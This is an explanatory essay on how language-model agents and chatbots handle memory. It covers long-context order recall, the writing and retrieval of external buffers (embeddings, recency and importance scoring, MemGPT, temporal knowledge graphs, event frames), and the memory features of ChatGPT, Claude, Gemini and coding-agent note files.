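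Some language models can recover the order of passages in a long context to some extent. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) put all of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, into the context of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and asked which of two passages came first. Both models reached at least 70% accuracy on widely separated passages but stayed near chance on close ones, much as human readers did. In 2024, Mixtral 8x7B had performed near chance on excerpts less than a third as long.

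The researchers also shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which ruins the plot, and accuracy held up. So the models were not reconstructing the story or relying on having memorized a famous book.

The researchers then traced the ability to a single attention head in each model. The values this head stores for the book include a signal that changes steadily with position, and when the passage appears again in the question, the head retrieves that signal. In the 8B model, an average of 64% of the head's attention across the entire novel went to the original passage. When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% in both models, to near chance. Strengthening it raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%.

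This is good evidence that the context window holds order as well as content. But the task favors the model because the question repeats 50 words of the book exactly, which makes the passage easy to match. A request for everything that happened at the museum would not give the model exact wording to match.

The work also gives a reason for caution about more efficient forms of attention. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, ran the same novel through Llama 3.1 8B with a modification called EM-LLM. It starts a new episode wherever the text becomes surprising, and each layer retrieves only a few past episodes, totaling at most 4,096 tokens. The model roughly matched human readers with ordinary attention but scored at chance over the full book with EM-LLM, even when it had retrieved the right episodes, probably because they came back without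 information about when they occurred. Only a test could show whether DeepSeek's compressed caches preserve order better, since this can't be inferred from their size.

*EMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about an agent's history in games, includes a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With that history in its context, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 49.3% of questions about the first 50 steps of text games. It got 72% when the answer took a single step to find, 52% on questions about time and 35% when it had to combine several steps. Games and invented novels are too different to compare these scores directly with GPT-4o's, but questions about one event are still much easier than questions about several.

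Context windows and caches have improved more than models' ability to collect everything relevant from a long text. Anthropic's newer models accept a million tokens, whereas several models in the 2024 order test accepted at most 8,000. An 8-billion-parameter model can also judge the order of events across a novel. There is less evidence that models have improved at gathering many related events, though stronger models released during 2026 may do better than GPT-5.1.

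### Would a long enough window be sufficient?

Pink and colleagues consider the objection to their own position that an agent may not need a separate memory if better architectures give a model practically unlimited access to past text. They reply that this approach requires knowing in advance the longest period that will ever matter, and that very long periods either take too many resources or force a compression that may lose key details.

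The argument that long contexts take too much computation is weaker than it was in early 2025. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the computation for each new token hardly rises with the length of the context, up to a million tokens. But even if this trend continues and long contexts come to need almost no extra computation, the agent will still forget what happened on Monday, because a longer window does not preserve its contents when the session closes.

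Even a session that the operator never closes would depend on an external store, with a simple retrieval rule of fetching everything. The text or the cache would have to be kept between requests, possibly for years. A replacement model could not use the old cache, because the keys and values in it were computed with a particular set of weights, so after an upgrade someone would have to rebuild the context from the saved transcript.

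*KV-LTM* proposes saving the caches from one session to the next as a personal assistant's long-term memory. The model then doesn't have to process old text again, but the saved cache is also an external store. The figures given for an 8-billion-weight Llama model imply about 1.3 terabytes a year for roughly 10 million tokens, compared with about 40 MB for the same tokens as text. That many tokens wouldn't fit into the model's window at once, so a program would still have to choose which caches to load.

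Fetching an agent's whole history is sensible while that history is short. If Monday's transcript is all there is, the operator should probably just include it on Thursday. The agent then has to find a single event, the rule about the backup, in a short text, and GPT-4o already did well on that kind of question in 2024.

But an agent's history grows every day and eventually exceeds any fixed window. An agent that adds 50,000 tokens each working day fills a million-token window in four weeks and a ten-million-token window in about ten months. Well before the window is full, the agent may start to overlook some relevant events, as GPT-4o did at 100,000 tokens.

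It would also start each session with the same weights and have to relearn the same general lessons from the same transcripts. Pink and colleagues want agents to improve slowly by periodically moving such lessons into the weights. Until that works reliably, an agent with more than a few weeks of history needs a program to choose which parts of that history to include in the model's context.

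## How an external memory buffer is written, searched and put back into the input

Such a program saves items, called entries, while the agent works or just afterwards, and later searches for entries relevant to a new task. Selecting those entries is called retrieval, and adding them to the context so that the model reads them as input is called re-injection.

### The memory equation

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, write one step of such an agent as

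y_t ~ f_θ(φ(o_t, s_t) ⊕ ψ(M_t; q_t))

- t counts the steps, and y_t is the model's output at step t.
- o_t is the newest input, such as a user's message or the result of a tool. s_t is whatever else the agent is keeping track of, such as its goal and its plan. φ sets both out as text.
- M_t is the content of the buffer, and q_t is the query, the text or data that the program searches with. ψ finds the entries that match the query and sets them out as text.
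- ⊕ joins the two parts, in most systems by putting one text after the other.

This is the earlier formula y ~ f_θ(context), with the context split into what is new and what comes out of the buffer. After the agent has taken an action a_t, the program updates the buffer:

M_{t+1} = Write(M_t, o_t, a_t, s_t)

M has a subscript and θ does not because the buffer changes from step to step while the model is frozen. Monday's work can therefore affect Thursday's answer only through M.

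Du (2026) points out in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that an agent's actions determine what it saves, which then shapes its later actions, so one bad entry can cause problems for many steps.

### Choosing what to save

Monday's session could go into the buffer in several forms.

| Form | What the buffer would hold from Monday |
|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | The log, the agent's commands and its report to the engineer, word for word |
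| Extracted fact | "The nightly backup ends at 02:00." |
| Summary | "The nightly run failed because the backup had locked the tables. Reran it and moved the start to 02:15." |
| Reflection | "Overnight jobs here tend to collide, so check what else is running." |
| Graph link | nightly job → must start after → nightly backup |
| Code | A script that checks for locked tables before it starts the job |

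The verbatim passage keeps everything but may be thousands of tokens long. The other forms are shorter because a person or a program guessed on Monday what would matter later. That guess can be wrong, and the extracted fact leaves out the nightly job while the reflection leaves out 02:00.

In the simplest systems, a fixed rule controls saving, for example by summarizing the conversation every twenty turns. Others give the model tools for saving and let it decide how to use them, and a few train the model with reinforcement learning to use them well. Du notes that fixed rules are predictable and easy to debug but apply regardless of content. A model with saving tools can judge content, but only as well as it follows its instructions.

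Models seem to choose poorly what to save for episodic memory. *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory over long periods, found that no model wrote dated records of events unless prompted. Models systematically failed to answer questions about the past until the software recorded every event automatically, after which their answers were nearly perfect. Developers who want an agent to recall past events should probably have the software record them rather than rely on the model to do it.

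### Searching by meaning

To make entries searchable, most systems compute an embedding for each one. This is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate small model produces from the text, so that texts of similar meaning have similar lists. The program stores the list next to the entry. When a query comes in, it computes an embedding for the query too and compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

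cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

Here q · m means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The program sorts the entries by cosine and takes the k highest, which is called top-k retrieval. Jiang and colleagues describe storing independent pieces of text and searching them this way as the simplest and most widely used design. Du adds that many systems combine top-k retrieval with keyword search and filters for things like dates.

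The size of an entry affects what the search returns. If each sentence or tool call has its own embedding, the search is precise, but it can return one step of an investigation without the rest. The line about the backup has little influence on a single embedding of the whole session. Du recommends indexing at several sizes and selecting the right one during the search.

### Thursday's request as a query

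Suppose that on Monday the agent did save the rule about the backup and the change to the schedule. The buffer also holds two notes about the sales team. In this example, each text's embedding has only three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns sales reporting, scheduling and the database. The numbers in a real embedding have no such plain meaning.

Let the embedding of Thursday's request for earlier sales figures be (3, 1, 0).

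| Entry | Embedding | Cosine with the request | Cosine with a rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly job must not start before the backup ends at 02:00. | (0, 3, 2) | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| The nightly job now starts at 02:15 instead of 01:30. | (0, 3, 1) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The sales team goes through the figures at its morning meeting. | (3, 2, 0) | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| The sales figures now come with a breakdown by region. | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.38 |

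With k = 2 and the request itself as the query, the program selects the two notes about sales and ranks the backup rule last. The search worked as designed, since the request and both notes are about sales figures. But the agent needs the backup rule, which shares almost no words with the colleague's request.

Jiang and colleagues put the underlying problem as a formula. Ideally the program would choose the set of entries r that leads to the best result:

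r* = argmax_{r ⊆ M_t} E[U(a_t | o_t, r, s_t)]

U measures how well the agent's action turns out, and E is the expected value. Systems can't compute this before the agent acts, so they use similarity instead, which is a poor substitute on Thursday.

A common remedy is to have the model write the query. Du's example is a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, not the stored sentence that sounds most like the question. Here the agent might first work out that earlier figures require an earlier nightly job, and then search for "What limits how early the nightly job can start?" With (1, 3, 1) as the embedding of that question, the two entries from Monday come out on top, at 0.95 and 0.92. The context that the model finally reads then contains, in this order:

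1. the agent's standing instructions and its list of tools
2. a heading, "Notes from earlier sessions", with two lines under it: "Monday: The nightly job now starts at 02:15 instead of 01:30" and "Monday: The nightly job must not start before the backup ends at 02:00"
3. the colleague's request

The notes are ψ(M_t; q_t), which adds perhaps fifty tokens, and the rest is φ(o_t, s_t). The agent avoids repeating Monday's failure by reading two sentences. An hour before 02:15 is 01:15, which is 45 minutes too early, so the agent can offer the sales team at most 15 minutes or ask whether the backup could move.

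With k = 1, the model would have received only the new start time, 02:15, which it could have found in the schedule. Neither entry states that the backup caused the change, so the model has to guess the connection, and it can do so only if both entries are in its input.

### Recency and importance

*Generative Agents* (2023) added two further considerations to similarity. The project simulated a village of 25 characters, each run by the version of ChatGPT then available. The software wrote down everything a character did or noticed as a dated sentence in a "memory stream", and it ranked those sentences by a sum of three parts:

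score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity described above. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, so it halves in a little under six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each entry when the software saves it. The program rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the scores with equal weight. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

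We can see what the extra parts do by using Thursday's request without rewriting it. Suppose Monday's entries are 72 hours old, the note about the meeting is two weeks old, the one about regions is a day old, and no one has retrieved any of them since. Their importance ratings, in table order, are 9, 5, 3 and 2.

| Entry | Relevance | Recency | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup rule | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
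| New start time | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 1.21 |
| Morning meeting | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Breakdown by region | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

The backup rule now ranks in the top two, despite having the lowest relevance of the four, because of its assumed importance rating of 9. Under the original instructions, the model rated how poignant an event was, from brushing one's teeth at the low end to a breakup at the high end. A rule about a database backup might well get a 2 on that scale, which would reduce its total to 0.73, the lowest in the table. A developer who uses the formula for a work agent has to ask the model to rate a different kind of importance.

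*Generative Agents* also introduced reflections, which are insights the model draws from stored records. The software started a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It showed the model the 100 latest records and asked for three high-level questions that those records could answer. It then searched the stream for each question and asked the model for insights, along with the numbers of the records that supported them. The software added the insights to the stream as new entries with pointers to those records.

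For example, when the researchers asked one character, Klaus, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, the version without reflections named Wolfgang, a neighbor he met often but only in passing. The version with reflections on his own and Maria's devotion to research named Maria. A program can also follow the pointers from a general conclusion back to the events behind it.

### Letting the model manage the buffer

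*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model run searches, whereas in *Generative Agents* the software ran every search. The idea comes from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and the disk. The context window serves as the fast memory and a database serves as the disk.

The context has three parts: fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. The software also saves every message to a database. When the context reaches, say, 70% of the window, the software inserts a warning, and the model can call functions to save important points to the notes or to a separate archive. When the window is full, the software removes a large share of the messages from the queue, combines them with the previous summary into a new summary, and puts it at the front of the queue. The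 removed messages remain in the database, where the model can search them a page at a time. The model can also trigger another run as soon as a search finishes, which lets it do several searches in a row.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT, which can search past messages, with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 92.5% correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% when it had only a summary of the sessions. However, GPT-4 could have read the whole history, because the sessions contained about 60 messages in total and the researchers estimated that its context window, then about 8,000 tokens, could hold 140. The test therefore shows that searching the original messages works much better than relying on a summary, but not that it works better than reading them all.

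Many coding agents use note files, a simpler way to let the model manage its memory. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* mentions CLAUDE.md-style files as one form of this approach. The model edits the file, which is ordinary text, with the tools it uses for any other file, and the software copies it into the context when a session starts. There are no embeddings and no query, so ψ returns the whole file whatever q_t is.

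This would have served the agent with the data pipeline better than the similarity search did. The backup rule would have been in Thursday's context however the colleague phrased the request. An engineer could also open the file and correct it. But the whole file goes into every session's context, relevant or not, so it has to stay short, and somebody has to keep deciding what to remove.

### When a stored fact stops being true

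Suppose again that on Wednesday someone moves the end of the backup to 02:30, and that the agent finds out on Friday. The obvious way to update the buffer is to replace the old time with the new one. Mem0, a memory system from 2025, does roughly this. It extracts facts from the conversation and compares each with similar ones already in the store. According to *GASim* (2026), a language model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete one, or do nothing.

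Overwriting old entries keeps the buffer short but destroys the history. If an agent moved a nightly job to 02:00 on Thursday and the run failed, nobody could tell from the buffer on Friday why 02:00 had seemed safe.

A date on each entry helps only a little. *Time and Space* (2026) makes this point about *Generative Agents*: the time at which a program saved a memory is not the period during which the fact was true. Temporal knowledge graphs record both. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between two things, such as "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", the example in Zep's *Context Graph overview*. The company Zep sells a memory service built on a graph of this kind, which Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) presented in *Zep*. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), the graph has three levels: the raw messages, the people, things and facts extracted from them, and summaries of clusters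 of related items. Each fact carries four times. For the backup, they would be:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backup ends at 02:00 | unknown | Wednesday | Monday | Friday |
| The backup ends at 02:30 | Wednesday | still true | Friday | still in use |

A program can work out from this table that on Thursday the backup ended at 02:30 while the buffer still had 02:00, which explains the failed run. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) names this accurate history of changes as the benefit of retiring facts instead of overwriting them.

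The extra structure does not always help the model that reads the result. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that Zep stores times carefully but ignores them during retrieval. *Ground Truth First* compared graph links that had start and end times with a plainer record, in which the current entry mentions the old value in ordinary prose, as in "The backup ends at 02:30 (until Wednesday it ended at 02:00)." On questions about past values, the prose version got 79 of 81 right and the links got 72. The paper attributes the difference to retired links putting outdated values back into the model's input. A difference of seven questions is small, but the prose version is also easier to build.

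Systems also differ in when they settle a contradiction. Among the systems that *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reviews, MemStrata uses a fixed rule to mark the old fact as superseded, while APEX-MEM only adds entries and waits for a question before working out which one applies. If a system waits, a mistaken judgment doesn't alter the store, but the program has more to sort through for every question.

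### Keeping an event in one piece

None of this fixes the problem with k = 1, where the model could receive the new start time without the reason for it. Several systems from 2026 try to fix this by storing each event as one unit.

In *Structured Episodic Event Memory* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each passage into a frame with fields for participants, action, time, place, cause and manner, plus a short summary and a pointer to the original text. For Monday, the participants would be the nightly job and the backup, the action would be the failed run, and the cause would be the locked tables. For each new frame, the model judges whether it belongs to the same event as the most similar older frame. If so, the model merges the two into one frame that points to all the original passages.

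Retrieval starts as usual, with the facts and passages that best match the query. The program then looks up the events those passages belong to and adds all the other passages from those events. If the search found only the change to 02:15, this step would also bring in the investigation that led to it, provided the model had put both into one event on Monday.

On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, Lu and colleagues report these results, all with the same language model writing the answers:

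| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Structured Episodic Event Memory | 65.0% |
| HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system | 60.6% |
| Similarity search with a strong embedding model | 58.4% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% |
| A-MEM, linked notes with keywords and tags | 55.2% |

The researchers' own system ranks first, as expected in a paper that introduces one. More surprisingly, a plain similarity search did slightly better than two systems that use a language model to extract or organize every entry, so elaborate processing when entries are stored doesn't guarantee better answers.

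*RippleMem* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on search. In its example, the buffer contains a dinner plan, the guest's dietary restriction and the type of restaurant, but in separate entries from different conversations, so a search for the dinner may find only the plan. RippleMem records who, where and when in each entry, and links entries that are close in meaning or that share people, places or times. Two entries whose times overlap get a time score of 1. Otherwise the score is exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the time gap between them and τ is a constant that sets how fast the score falls as the gap grows.

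After a first search, a language model checks whether the retrieved entries are enough to answer the question. If not, it describes what is missing, and the program searches for that among the neighbors of the best entries found so far. Compared with the strongest competing system, this method improved accuracy by about 4% in relative terms on one benchmark and by up to 12% on a version of LongMemEval. These gains are moderate, given that the method may call a language model several times before answering.

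In *ARTEM*, Tan, Subagdja and Tan tested a third design on the long invented book from the benchmark by Huet and colleagues, so it is easier to compare with a long context window. ARTEM stores each event under four headings (time, place, people and content) and matches each heading separately. If no stored event matches closely enough on every heading in the query, it returns nothing. It can also return only the latest match, or all matches in date order, which a similarity search can't do on its own.

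On questions about events that never happened, ARTEM scored 0.95, against 0.84 for GPT-4o with the entire book in its context. The two were close on questions with six or more matching events (0.51 against 0.53), but ARTEM was clearly worse when exactly one event matched (0.68 against 0.81), although it used a much smaller model that received only the retrieved events. The comparison somewhat favors ARTEM because it excludes 52 of the 600 questions, most of them with many matching events.

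The researchers scored the events that the store returned before any language model wrote an answer, and the score for six or more matches was 0.66. So an index with explicit fields for time, place and people seems to help gather many related events.

### Rating buffers on the five properties

Pink and colleagues also rated two kinds of external store. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches text from a database, usually by similarity search, and adds it to a model's input. The graph version also stores links between items.

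| Method | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single-shot learning | Instance-specific content | Contextual relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | no |
| Graph-based retrieval | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | unclear |

The first two columns are easy to accept because a file lasts as long as someone keeps it, and a model can reason about an entry that is in its context.

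Marking single-shot learning "unclear" seems too cautious. Pink and colleagues correctly observe that researchers seldom test external stores for it, but a program can save an event after one exposure. Whether the agent benefits from that exposure depends on retrieval, as Thursday's request showed. Whether an entry's content is instance-specific depends on its form. A verbatim passage from Monday records what happened that day, while the reflection that overnight jobs tend to collide could come from any week.

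The "no" under contextual relations is fair for a plain similarity search. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares external stores to the hippocampus, which acts as an index that binds together the parts of an experience. A plain store's index instead groups entries by meaning. In the index, the rule about the backup is close to other statements about backups, whatever their date, and may be far from Monday's other events. The embedding doesn't include what came before the rule, what it explained or which log it came from unless the entry's text mentions them.

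The event-based systems are newer than this rating and address much of the criticism behind it. A frame with a time, a cause and a pointer to its source holds contextual relations, at least those the model noticed when it filled in the fields. Pink and colleagues had already objected that specifying the kinds of context in advance is restrictive. For example, Monday's frame has no field for who asked about the failure or what the agent checked and ruled out, and a later task may depend on either.

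The original transcript covers those cases, and as plain text it takes little storage. If every entry points to its place in the transcript, the agent can read what the fields left out, as long as the search found the right entry.

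## Memory features in chatbots and coding agents

Most people who use an external memory buffer do so through a chatbot, where it appears in the settings as "memory". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer this feature. Their software saves short texts about the user and adds some of them to the input of a frozen model, so the memory equation applies to these products. Coding agents mostly rely on plain files. These systems differ mainly in who writes the texts, what the texts contain, when the model reads them and who can delete them.

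### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of ChatGPT's users and launched it in April. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or the model could save a detail unprompted. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

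The software stores each saved memory as an item in a list, separate from the chats. If the parent deletes the chat about jellyfish, the memory stays until somebody deletes it too.

By 2026 OpenAI was fairly critical of this design. *Dreaming*, its post announcing the replacement, likens the old system to a person who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The model wrote to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries went stale and users had to update them by hand, according to a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott.

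### The process OpenAI calls dreaming

In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well as the saved list, at first only for paying subscribers. It used the first version of dreaming, a background process that reviews a user's chat history and writes up what seems worth keeping. Dreaming ran alongside the saved list for a year because, according to OpenAI, it was not good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, is meant to work without the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile rather than a bulleted list.

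The system writes a saved memory when something in the conversation triggers it. Dreaming combines many conversations and doesn't need a particular message to trigger a write, so a preference mentioned in passing in several chats can end up in the profile without anyone asking for it.

The process also revises what it wrote earlier. In OpenAI's example, the profile first contains "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without the user having to mention being back.

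The tense matters because the sentence the software puts into context may be the model's only information about where the user is. OpenAI demonstrates this with a user who is back in California and asks for take-out that is still open. ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore if the memory entry is stale, and places near the user's home if it has been revised.

Here the buffer M in the memory equation changes because the date has changed, without a new message or action. This is convenient, but it relies on a guess. If the user canceled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the profile could record a trip that didn't happen.

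Going through the chats of hundreds of millions of users takes far more computation than adding a line to a list. OpenAI says it reduced the computation needed to run dreaming for free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

### What ChatGPT's users can see and delete

Users can read the profile on a page called the memory summary and make corrections there, either by typing them or by highlighting a passage and changing it. The summary is a high-level view and may omit details, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some answers are followed by a list of the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to them, but this list may also be incomplete.

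Users could read every saved item in the old list. One participant in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had used the list to configure ChatGPT and found the change disruptive. Users can switch back where OpenAI offers the choice.

Removing information from ChatGPT's memory can take several steps. If a user selects "Don't mention this again" for an acquaintance, ChatGPT will bring that person up less, but the chats about them remain. To remove the person completely, the user has to delete every saved memory, chat and file that mentions them, and disconnect apps such as Gmail if the person appears there. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

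Users can also start a temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories.

### How OpenAI grades its own system

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory on three aims. The first is to carry useful context forward. In OpenAI's example, a photographer asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic shopping list, but with memory it names the photographer's camera and recommends a part that fits. The second aim is to follow preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas. The third is to stay current, which OpenAI tests with prompts whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed.

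These are the company's results as The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give them:

| Aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first version of dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follow preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

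Neither outlet gives a 2024 score for staying current. The gains are large and fit the change in design, since a system that waits for the user to say "remember" will miss most of the information needed to answer later questions. But in 2026 ChatGPT still failed about one in six tests of recall, one in four of staying current, and more than one in four of preferences.

OpenAI designed these tests, ran them and graded the answers, so the scores need an outside check. If the model that wrote the answers in 2026 was stronger than the one used in 2024, part of the gain comes from the model rather than its memory. The post also says the model "is then rewarded" when it uses the context correctly. In machine learning, a reward is usually a training signal, so OpenAI may have trained the system on questions much like the ones in the test.

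### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude's memory reached subscribers in October 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features*, 2025) and all users in March 2026 (Syracuse University). At that time, it combined a user's chats into one summary and refreshed it every 24 hours. A few organizations still have this version, but for everyone else, Claude now saves separate topics during the conversation.

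Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take the change into account in the next conversation. With a daily summary, the change might not carry over until the next day.

With the quicker method, deleting a chat no longer removes the topic saved from it. The user has to delete the topic separately, as with ChatGPT's saved memories. In the older version, the software rebuilt the summary from the remaining chats, so a deleted chat's contribution disappeared within a day. However, Anthropic now lists every topic in the settings, where the user can open, edit or delete each one.

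By default, Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion or politics to its memory, though users can allow it to. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if a user asks.

Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their old chats. This is retrieval-augmented generation, as in the previous section. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the answer links to the chats it drew on.

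Google's Gemini combines several memory stores. Users can write instructions or dictate them in a chat, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries like "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini also produces chat summaries and "personalised insights", which Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists among the data Google collects. Since January 2026, some subscribers have also been able to connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history. All this is far too much to include in every request, and Android Authority (2026) reports that Gemini selects only the most relevant information when it needs it.

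For a long time, users had little control over individual facts in Gemini's memory. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* mentions complaints about this on Google's developer forum. In November 2026, Google began to roll out a page where users can see, correct and delete what Gemini has stored. According to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026), the page also shows when an item was added or changed.

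Connected apps make deletion harder. To remove a fact that Gemini got from an email, the user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Google explains that if the user does only one of these, Gemini might still find the fact in the app or in an old chat.

### The files that coding agents read

A coding agent's note files are usually in the project's code folder. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, while OpenAI's Codex and several other agents read AGENTS.md. People write these files by hand, have the agent add to them, or both. The files typically contain the commands that run the tests, the team's conventions, and warnings about past problems.

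The data pipeline agent's file is in the shared project folder, so it is available to both the engineer who asked about the failed run on Monday and the colleague who opened a session on Thursday. A chatbot's general memory belongs to one account. On Anthropic's plans for organizations, even the owner can't view or edit a member's entries. If Monday's rule about the backup had gone into the engineer's account, no search in the colleague's session could have found it.

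Most software teams also keep such a folder under version control, using a program such as Git to record each change with its author, date and a short message. Git can add context to a bare instruction that the nightly job must not start before 02:00. It can show that the engineer added the line on Monday and, if she wrote a useful message, that she did so after a failed run. This restores part of the "when" and "why" that episodic memory requires, but the agent sees it only if it looks up the history. Gemini's record of changes is the nearest equivalent in a chatbot. Anthropic's audit logs for organizations don't include individual members' edits.

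The four kinds of memory compare as follows:

| Memory | Who writes it | Content | When the model reads it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A background process, with corrections from the user | A prose profile, or a list in the older version | When it seems likely to improve the answer | The user, separately in each place |
| Claude | The model during a chat, or the user in the settings | Separate topics | In later chats, unless the user turns memory off | The user; an organization's retention rules may also remove entries |
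| Gemini | The user and Gemini's software | Instructions, chat summaries and insights | When it seems relevant | The user, who may also have to disconnect an app |
| Coding agent's file | People, the agent, or both | Commands, conventions and warnings | At the start of a session | Anyone who can edit the project folder |

As the last column shows, a colleague or the agent itself can delete the backup rule from the file by mistake, although Git makes it easy to restore.

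### Moving memories to another company's assistant

Because the chatbots' memories are text, users can take them to a competitor. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can paste into the assistant they are leaving to get a list of every stored memory, with dates if available and in the user's own words where possible. They then paste the answer into a box in Claude's settings, and Claude extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries.

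Google announced similar tools in *Make the switch* (2026), and Gemini can also import a user's full chat history. Android Authority notes that the companies' services don't connect directly, so users have to export and upload everything by hand. It also says Google is interested in the feature because people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history.

The transfer is possible only because the record is text stored outside the model. ChatGPT's information about a vegetarian with an underwater camera is a few sentences that any language model can read. If OpenAI kept that information in the weights or as a saved key-value cache, the user would have no text to paste. For the same reason, a user's memories can survive when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot.

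The copy is inexact because one model writes out the memories it finds in its context and another decides which to keep. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The prompt also asks the old assistant to confirm that its list is complete, which it can't reliably do if the software has shown it only part of the store. Uploading a chat history avoids losing what the old assistant would leave off its list, but the new assistant still has to search the history.

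### "Remember" and "learn"

Anthropic writes that memory turns Claude from a "stateless chat interface" into a "knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". After an import, users can click a button to see what Claude "learned" about them. OpenAI similarly describes dreaming as a way for ChatGPT to learn from many conversations.

A chatbot service with memory can fairly be said to remember, just as the amnesic patient K.C. could have used a diary to report what he did last week. The model itself does not remember, because it is as stateless with memory switched on as with it off. Users can easily check this in Anthropic's settings by turning memory off for a single chat, after which the same model answers without any of the saved topics.

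These products can "learn" from a user in two ways. Updating a profile affects that user's later chats. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, which can change the weights of a later model for everyone. Each has its own setting, so turning off memory does not opt a user out of training.

Even for the service as a whole, "remember" suggests more than a profile provides. Someone who remembers planning a trip can usually say roughly when she planned it and what she decided against. The profile in OpenAI's Singapore example records that the user likes wildlife photography, needs strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar, but not the occasions on which the user said so. In terms of the five properties, the profile lasts and the model can reason with it, but it contains little about particular events and their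 circumstances.

That makes it closer to semantic memory about a single person. K.C.'s knowledge of his old car was similar. The name "dreaming" suggests the consolidation of memories in the brain. Both processes turn many events into general knowledge, but OpenAI's produces text and does not change the model's weights.

The sentence about having gone to Singapore in July 2026 is a partial exception because it records a dated event. Old chats come much closer to episodic memory. If the photographer wants to know why she decided against a second flash last March, a search of her chats can return the conversation and the reasons she gave, which a list of her equipment would not include. OpenAI's three aims don't cover questions like this, so an assistant could score 100% on all of them and still be unable to report what its user discussed last Tuesday.

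## Errors in stored and re-injected memories

If a photographer asks ChatGPT why she decided against a second flash, it can report her reasons only if the software still has the chat where she gave them, the search finds that chat, and the model uses what it reads. The software may never save the needed fact, may distort it in a summary, or may fail to retrieve it. The model may ignore an entry in its context or apply one where it doesn't belong.

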